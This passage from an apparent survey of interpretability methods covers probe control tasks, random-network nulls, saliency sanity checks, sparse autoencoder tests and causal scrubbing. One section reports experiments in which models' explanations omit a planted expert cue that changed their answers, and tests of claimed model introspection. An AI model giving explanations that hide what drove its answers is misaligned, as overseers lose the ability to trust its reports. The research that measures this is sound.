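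The control task also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, and the linear probe did too, with 97.2% accuracy on the first and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. The first layer is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify from it, and the probe may have used word identity instead of any representation of grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* interprets this result cautiously, since it fits that explanation but does not confirm it.

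### Should a good probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the activations $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains of it once the activations are known. Nobody can compute the last term exactly, but the average loss of any probe $q$ is at least as large, so

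$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the tag or the probe has learned the task, since a probe can only learn what the activations contain.

They also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. The random tags also remove ambiguity, because in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in any real task.

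The argument about information is correct, but it applies equally to any network that keeps its inputs distinct, however little the network has learned. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can be recovered from its activations with unlimited computing power, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues prove this themselves and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They suggest that researchers study how easily a property can be extracted, and leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

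Their control changes the activations instead of the labels. A control function $c$ replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and the gain is the information lost, $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$. They measured the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with fastText vectors, which ignore context, as the control. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages, and was at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty about the tag (in Korean). In Turkish it was −4.2%, although a true gain can never be negative. Estimates can be negative because the probes learn from limited data, and some information is harder to extract from BERT's activations than from simple word vectors. Ease of extraction therefore matters even in this study, whose theory leaves it out. The small gains also support Hewitt and Liang's original worry, because a probe given only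 the word's identity can already do most of the task.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They split the probe's loss into three parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of tags given the activations, and the last term measures how far the probe is from it. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has fitted the task well, and the loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Zhu and Rudzicz then showed that selectivity, if measured with this loss instead of accuracy, estimates $I(T;R)$ with an error of

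$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_c) + \text{constant},$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the same distributions for the control task. The error of the control-function method has the same form. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

Their experiments support this much less than they claim. They ranked over 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and report that the criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They point out that the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion have similar correlations, but those are also low, at 0.06 to 0.18. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the proof treats the control labels as independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's design, the label is a fixed function of the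 word, and the activations encode the word, which is how a probe can get 92.8% of the random tags right.

### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the correct tags, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. One method works like this:

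1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags.

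The total number of bits is the description length. If the activations make the tags easy to predict, the probe learns the rule early and the rest of the message takes few bits. Tags that the probe has to memorise take many bits, because it can't predict the tag of a word it hasn't seen before. Voita and Titov also used a second method, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and the bits for them count towards the total, so a complicated probe adds more bits than a simple one.

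Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has low selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The corresponding description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits by the first method, and 85 and 470 by the second. The accuracies differed by less than six points, but the description length for random tags was more than five times that for real tags, and this difference appeared without first finding a probe of the right size. Voita and Titov report that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy did not.

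This largely answers Pimentel and colleagues, because the probe may memorise but needs more bits to do so. The comparison between ELMo's layers remains unsettled, though. On the second layer, the real tags took 103 kilobits to encode and the random ones 612, both more than on the first. The increase for random tags fits the idea that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. But the real tags still take the fewest bits on the first layer, either because it represents parts of speech more plainly or because it makes words easier to tell apart.

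### Readable but unused

A probe can have high selectivity and a short description length for a property that the network never uses. Ravichander and colleagues raised this problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. A control task with random labels cannot detect it, because the probe has found information that really is in the activations.

The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a probing result as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. Interventions that test whether the model uses this information also need controls, because almost any damage to the activations will change the output. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties from the activations and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. They also checked whether putting the properties back reversed the effect.

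*Representation Without Control* (2026), a newer example, studies Google's Gemma model and the realization effect, the finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after losses on paper than after losses they have actually taken. The relevant condition could be read from the activations with a linear readout, but pushing the activations along the readout's direction did not control the model's behaviour. The result may be specific to Gemma or to tasks with numerical answers.

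### Controls for large language models

Random word tags control for memorisation. Many probes on today's large models are small linear classifiers for a concept such as sentiment, and these can make a different mistake by picking up another property that tends to accompany the concept.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof that accuracy can miss this. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Compare the scores

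$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.8N.$$

Under $s_2$, reviews that criticise the service score 0 or 0.8, and reviews that praise it score 1 or 1.8. Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both classify service perfectly. But $s_2$ also changes when someone rewrites only the remarks about food.

Klein measured how often this happens by training 70 probes per task on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the restaurant training data, opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, across the nine Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. On short biographies, changing only the person's gender moved a surgeon-or-nurse score by 9% to 42% of the gap across 65 equally accurate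 probes. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how large these shifts were.

The probe's training data caused most of the systematic shifts. They largely disappeared when Klein broke the correlation in that data, although some remained for food and service. Choosing probes by their accuracy on cases where the two properties disagree also helped. For biographies in Qwen, this cut the average shift from 22% to 13%, and to 3% when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the gender direction. All of this requires someone to have thought of the second property. Language models made most of the edits and also judged whether each one had changed only what it should.

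Researchers can also compare a probe with baselines that don't use the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a language model represents later steps before it chooses between two actions. On one target designed to resist shortcuts, a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice had a paired accuracy of 0.195, compared with 0.020 for the probe on the activations.

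Relabelling and input-only baselines have been most damaging to some claims about introspection, the idea that a language model can observe its own internal states. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations for short descriptions of right and wrong actions, then sorted the descriptions into two groups by the probe's output. They showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. But the groups roughly matched right and wrong, so the model could have succeeded just by reading the descriptions.

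Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. The new probe still defines a direction in the activations, so a model that could inspect its activations might still predict the groups, even though they no longer follow the meaning of the text. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the larger group. A model might have access to meaningful directions but not arbitrary ones, so this is a strict test. Singh and colleagues therefore also looked at labels that Ji-An's team had taken from the main directions of variation in the activations, without using right and wrong. Probes that saw only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer, predicted these labels at least as well as the models did.

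They found the same in a second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), about conflicts between what a model has learned and the claims in its prompt. Models had to predict which of three groups a conflict fell into, based on the strength of each belief in their activations. Probes that saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 1 to 9 points higher than the models in all four comparisons. The probes had up to 450 training examples and the models only 30, so the scores are not a fair comparison of skill, but they do show that the labels are partly predictable without access to the model's internal conflict.

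Singh and colleagues take a different approach to a third kind of experiment, in which researchers add a concept directly to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. The model cannot infer the answer from the input text, but it might report an intervention whenever anything seems unusual. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept and the activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to detect the real interventions, often reported an intervention in these trials too. They still failed to tell the two cases apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they leave open that models could learn to make the distinction.

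### Nulls that remove a single variable

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this approach into a general rule and cites Singh and colleagues as a precedent. Under this rule, every favourable result needs a null, which is a comparison run that removes the identity of the variable being tested and matches everything else as closely as possible. Only the amount by which the result exceeds the null counts as evidence about the variable.

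Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned the expert. The models could still be using the expert's choice internally when they explain their answers, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of that in the activations.

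One experiment copied activations from the computation that produced a model's answer into the one that produced its explanation. This moved the model's next-word predictions by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing which option the expert names. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved the predictions by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another computation, regardless of which option the expert had named.

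The main experiment fitted directions in the activations that encode which option the expert named. They predicted the differences between activations for different options very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97 on questions not used in the fitting. Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction at one position and measured the change in the explanation's next-word predictions, using two nulls:

- a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations;
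- a direction from the same fitting procedure, after shuffling the option labels separately for each training question.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction had a clear effect, which was larger than the random direction's in all three repetitions. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would have reported a success. But the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. The rule fixed in advance required this share to be reliably below 50%, so the result failed.

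The failure is better evidence about the nulls than about the model. The effect was only 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice, which would be weak evidence even without a null. The shuffling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, so it removed slightly more than the variable's identity. A failed test of one small edit at one position cannot show that the explanation does not depend on the expert. Eftekharizadeh accepts all three limits and claims only that use of the cue is "not established".

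The other two main models also failed, one with no detectable effect and the other with an effect of about 0.0001. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, when Eftekharizadeh replaced the signal for one option with the signal for another instead of erasing it. But that edit was about three times as large as the one along the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as large as the one along the random direction. The edits differed in size even though every direction was scaled to the same length, because the size of an edit also depends on how much the activations vary along that direction. The pass may therefore reflect only the size of the edit, not which option the expert named.

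## Would the method find the same thing in an untrained network?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. The scanner divided the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tested each voxel for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* reported that 16 of 8,064 voxels passed the test, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

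The threshold was p < 0.001, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong when there is nothing to find. About eight of the 8,064 voxels should therefore pass by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that none would pass is about 1 in 3,000. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were left, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25. Software for these corrections already existed, but many researchers didn't use it. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported uncorrected results.

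The dead salmon was a good test because everyone knew it had no brain activity, so any activity the analysis found had to be an error. A null network provides a similar test in interpretability. Its weights are random and it has learned nothing, so if a method finds a learned mechanism in it, the method is at fault.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small version of the salmon experiment. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a 2018 language model, with all the weights randomised, and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because the information it found is real. The photographs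 had no effect on the salmon's brain, but the random network receives the words of the review and passes much of that information on. Beating chance is therefore too weak a test, and a probe on the trained network should have to do better than the same probe on random networks.

### Counting the random networks that do as well

To make this comparison, a researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and gets a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then randomises the weights $B$ times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including training a new probe. The p-value is

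$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks that score at least } T}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more random draw, and each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to rank first.

With $B = 20$, a trained network that beats every null network gets $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one null network does as well, $p = 2/21 \approx 0.095$, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level. With $B = 100$, the smallest possible value is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$, and the trained network can still pass if four null networks match it ($5/101 \approx 0.0495$), but not if five do ($6/101 \approx 0.059$). The false-positive rate is at most 5% in both cases, but a larger $B$ makes the test better at detecting real differences.

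Testing each layer separately makes a false positive more likely, as testing many voxels did in the salmon study. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For BERT's 12 layers, the threshold becomes $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 null networks.

### Three probing results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each time.

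The first experiment trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the networks with random weights. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, though, and a test with 1,000 sentences could have missed a small difference.

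Random networks do this well partly because random weights don't destroy much information. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from the activations $h$ by computing $w \cdot h$, and a random layer then multiplies $h$ by an invertible matrix $R$. A new probe with weights $w' = (R^{-1})^{\top} w$ recovers exactly the same answer, because

$$w' \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h.$$

A real layer is more complicated, but the original word vectors also stay in the running list. Even with random embeddings, "awful" has the same vector every time it appears, so a probe can learn that reviews containing that vector tend to be negative.

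The second experiment predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. This fits the results of control tasks, where a probe could get most tags right just by identifying the word. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is available in the word vectors and survives the random layers.

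The third experiment revisited a claim by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) that language models contain linear representations of space. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the places' names. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for.

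The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so nearly half the variation was predictable before the first layer. In the null networks, whose layers were random, this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The difference is almost certainly real, but it spans that many standard deviations because the null networks varied very little, not because it is large. The experiment supports the claim that the trained layers improve the map, although most of the map was already in the embeddings.

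### The saliency map tests

Comparisons with random networks became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to a classifier's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argued that a map can help debug a model only if it depends on the model's weights. The paper's simplest example is the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The function's gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each input, is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do.

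One test randomised the weights of real classifiers all at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output layer back to the input. A useful attribution map should change each time. A second test compared the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, although both had done well on other measures.

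A saliency map can look right and still fail to explain the classifier. An edge detector, for example, outlines the dog in a photograph without using the classifier at all, and a person who expects the classifier to rely on the dog will find the outline convincing.

Two replies in 2021 questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argued that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test. When a photograph contains one prominent object, a correct map and an outline of the object cover many of the same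 pixels, so a method may fail the original test partly because of the photograph.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients by discarding negative values as they pass back through the network. The paper also found that results depend on how the weights are randomised, so a method may pass with one kind of random network and fail with another.

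*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascade on a new image classifier. The classifier's maps changed a great deal, and the paper takes this as a sign that they show what the model relies on. That conclusion is too strong, because a map of pure noise, generated from the weights by a fixed formula, would also change completely whenever the weights did. The test can rule out a map that doesn't depend on the network, but a map that passes may still be wrong.

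### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders seem better protected against this problem, because researchers check whether each feature has a consistent meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether those checks can tell a trained network from a random one. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

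- the model with its original starting weights, before any training;
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it appeared.

A language model was given texts on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Only the version with noise in place of embeddings scored close to 0.5.

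That last version kept the trained weights in every layer, but a word's vector changed each time it appeared. The random networks had random weights throughout but gave each word the same vector every time. In this experiment, consistent input vectors affected the score more than trained layers did. This doesn't show that training contributes nothing, because a trained network has never processed noise before and is unlikely to produce anything meaningful from it.

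Heap and colleagues offer a simple reason why random layers would keep features that a sparse autoencoder can find. Suppose that the input is already a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. After a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $R$,

$$Rx = (RD)z + R\varepsilon.$$

The dictionary has changed from $D$ to $RD$, but the same few features are active. In language, a feature might be as simple as the presence of a particular word. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

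The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. In the trained models, each feature's activity tended to be spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. The spread stayed lower in the random models because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and gets an excellent score, so the average score can fail to distinguish a network that has learned abstract concepts from one that only tracks words.

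Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap's team also found relatively low scores for the smallest random networks. They suggest that chess is different because a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't necessarily appear sparsely in the input, whereas many useful concepts in language do. If so, random networks should score closest to trained ones when the input already comes in meaningful pieces.

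In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarising reactions from several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated method of describing features. That is compatible with Heap and colleagues' claim that high average scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation. They don't deny that sparse autoencoders find such computation.

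### Randomising the autoencoder

The random part can also be in the interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and prevented one of these parts from learning freely. In one version they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay above a limit. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

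They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone, for example by moving Paris to Japan while its people go on speaking French. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google:

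| Decoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Similarity to start at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The version with the 0.80 limit scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures cannot be used to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

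The 0.80 limit still lets the decoder learn a good deal, though. A direction that stays within it can reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a target perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The 0.95 limit lowers the maximum to 0.31, and the causal editing score is still 0.681, so the main point still holds, with a somewhat larger gap.

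The fully frozen versions did worse. Causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 with a frozen decoder and to 0.63 with a frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for their descriptions. Sparse probing scores fell least. At one setting, the frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70 and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Freezing the decoder hurts probing only slightly because the probe uses when features are active, which the encoder could still learn. Some of the autoencoder's 73,728 features are also bound to correlate with any given concept by chance.

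The paper's abstract says that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, but the results in its appendix favour the trained versions. Across two models and three layers, these were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, which may be too few to show a difference in the remaining cases. The results suggest that training usually helps, but by less than one would expect if these measures detected meaningful features.

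Defenders of sparse autoencoders could argue that features are meaningful in groups even if they aren't individually. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the probe the five best features, and the trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%. They reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so defending them as groups would give up much of the method's appeal. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on the method.

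Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives another reason to doubt the measures. He audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and recommends dropping two of its metrics. The others were noisier and worse at separating good autoencoders from bad ones than researchers had assumed. A trained autoencoder could therefore be much better than a partly random one and score only slightly higher.

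Training time also limits these comparisons. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov's team took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so twenty null runs for a single setting would take about ten days. A linear probe takes very little time to retrain.

### Choosing the null

Randomising every weight is only one way to build a null. Each null keeps some things fixed and scrambles others, so each tests something different. In the table, a block is one layer's attention heads and MLP.

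| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | Architecture and inputs | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Randomise all blocks, keep embeddings | Learned word vectors | Do the layers add to what the embeddings hold? |
| Randomise one block | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | Is the result tied to particular neurons? |
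| Shuffle the labels | The trained network's activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | When in training did the result appear? |

Researchers who randomise a network's weights must also choose their scale. In the Pythia experiments, networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than networks with their original starting weights did. Heap's team suspects that the size of the weights explains this. Matching it makes the comparison stricter by ruling out differences that arise only because the weights grew during training.

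Randomising one block is more specific, but the later blocks then receive activations unlike any in training. If a result disappears in those later blocks, the randomised block may have performed the relevant computation, or the unusual activations may have disrupted the blocks after it.

A rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe. It multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ that preserves lengths and angles, so a probe with weights $Qw$ gives the same answers on the rotated activations as a probe with weights $w$ gave on the originals, since $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$. But a random rotation can test a claim that one particular neuron represents sentiment, because it makes each coordinate a mixture of many neurons. If these coordinates are just as easy to interpret as the neurons were, the neurons were not special.

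Shuffled labels are the closest match to the problem in the salmon study, because they show how well a probe can do by luck. But they are an easy test to pass. Even the random version of BERT would pass it, because its activations contain information about the reviews.

Unlike an untrained network, a partly trained checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) has already learned something. If it scores as well as the finished network, it may have learned the property early.

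Failing to beat a null network does not prove that a property is absent. The comparison measures what training added, and a trained network may use information from its input without adding to it. For example, a sentiment classifier that reacts only to words such as "awful" could tie with random networks on a probe and still depend on those words for every answer, which an ablation would show. The result can also depend on the choice of score. Heap's networks had similar average description scores but clearly differed in how their activity was spread over tokens.

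A better result on the trained network than on random ones shows that training changed something the method can measure, but the researcher may still have mislabeled it. A toxicity probe that actually detects mentions of a demographic group could do better on the trained network than on all 100 random networks if training has made those mentions easier to decode. The better result also doesn't show that the network uses the property. Interventions can test whether it does, but they need to be tried on random networks too, because researchers have managed to align whole algorithms with random networks.

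## Does the behaviour survive when the parts said not to matter are replaced?

Any explanation of a network implies that some changes inside the network should not affect its behaviour. If a researcher claims that an attention head plays no part in completing a sentence, then giving that head its activation from a different sentence should not change the completion. If she claims that another head only records whether a number is above 3, then its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. She can test both predictions by swapping the activations and rerunning the network.

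In 2022, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a general procedure called causal scrubbing. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) represents a hypothesis as two graphs, one of the network's computation and one of the proposed interpretation, with each node in the second corresponding to a node in the first. The procedure then makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can in a single run and measures how well the network still performs.

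### Causal scrubbing on a small graph

Their example is a network that receives three numbers and outputs "true" or "false". Components A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and D combines their results into the output. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C and the third number should be irrelevant.

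Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output. A single run could go like this:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "true".
2. D should give "true" here, so pick another input for which it should also give "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A should give "true" and B "false". For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick any input whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 5).
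4. Give A the 4 as its first number, and take its other two numbers from a random input. Give B the 3 as its second number, and take its other two from a random input as well.
5. Run C on a random input.
6. Compute D from these activations and compare the output with the correct answer from step 1.

If the hypothesis is right, D still receives one "true" and one "false", and the output is still "true". But if A instead checks whether the first number is above 6, it gives "false" for the 4 where it would have given "true" for the 8, so the output is wrong. Over many runs, such errors raise the network's loss, a measure of error that is largest when the network is confident and wrong.

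Chan and colleagues resample activations, replacing them with those from other inputs. Like the averages in the IOI study, resampled activations keep any constant that D needs from C, which zeros would remove, but they also keep C's usual variation. Resampling can also reveal mistakes that zeroing misses. In the network with two redundant pathways, zeroing one left the output intact, but resampling it would give the wrong output on a quarter of inputs when $p = \tfrac12$.

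Chan and colleagues accept that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis. It depends only on which inputs the interpretation groups together, so it permits the same swaps whether high activation in A means "above 3" or "not above 3". Researchers may also rewrite the network's graph in any form that computes the same function, for instance by splitting an activation into the part along one direction and the rest. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the method.

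### The share of loss recovered

The usual score compares the scrubbed network with the original and with a baseline:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%.$$

The standard baseline is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs, so that each input is paired with the output for another input. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero. A hypothesis under which everything matters allows no swaps, so it automatically scores 100%. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is specific.

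The Redwood team first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no bracket closes before it opens. Earlier work suggested that two attention heads check the first condition and a third head checks the second condition.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
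|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the heads obtain this information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first hypothesis left out part of what two of the heads do, and it still recovered 88% of the loss. The team observed that this score alone would not have revealed the omission. Strings that start with a closing bracket usually fail the other checks too, so the wrong description of the heads agreed with the right one on most inputs. Causal scrubbing is weak at detecting this kind of error, in which the proposed feature correlates strongly with the real one.

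The baseline also makes the percentages look high. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. That is less than half the loss under the most detailed hypothesis, which still recovered 72%. Measured from 0.57 instead of 4.30, the best hypothesis in the table would recover about 48%, and the detailed one would score well below zero. The shuffled baseline is so high because the network is extremely confident, and shuffling turns many of its confident answers into confident mistakes. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they want to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. The detailed hypothesis does explain some of those guesses, since its accuracy is 82%, compared with 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

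The second trial gave less support to the standard account of induction heads. These attention heads continue repeated text. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a passage, they raise the probability of "ley" the next time "Durs" appears. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine where to attend, then copies a value from the tokens it attends to. In the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from a first-layer head that copies information from the previous token.

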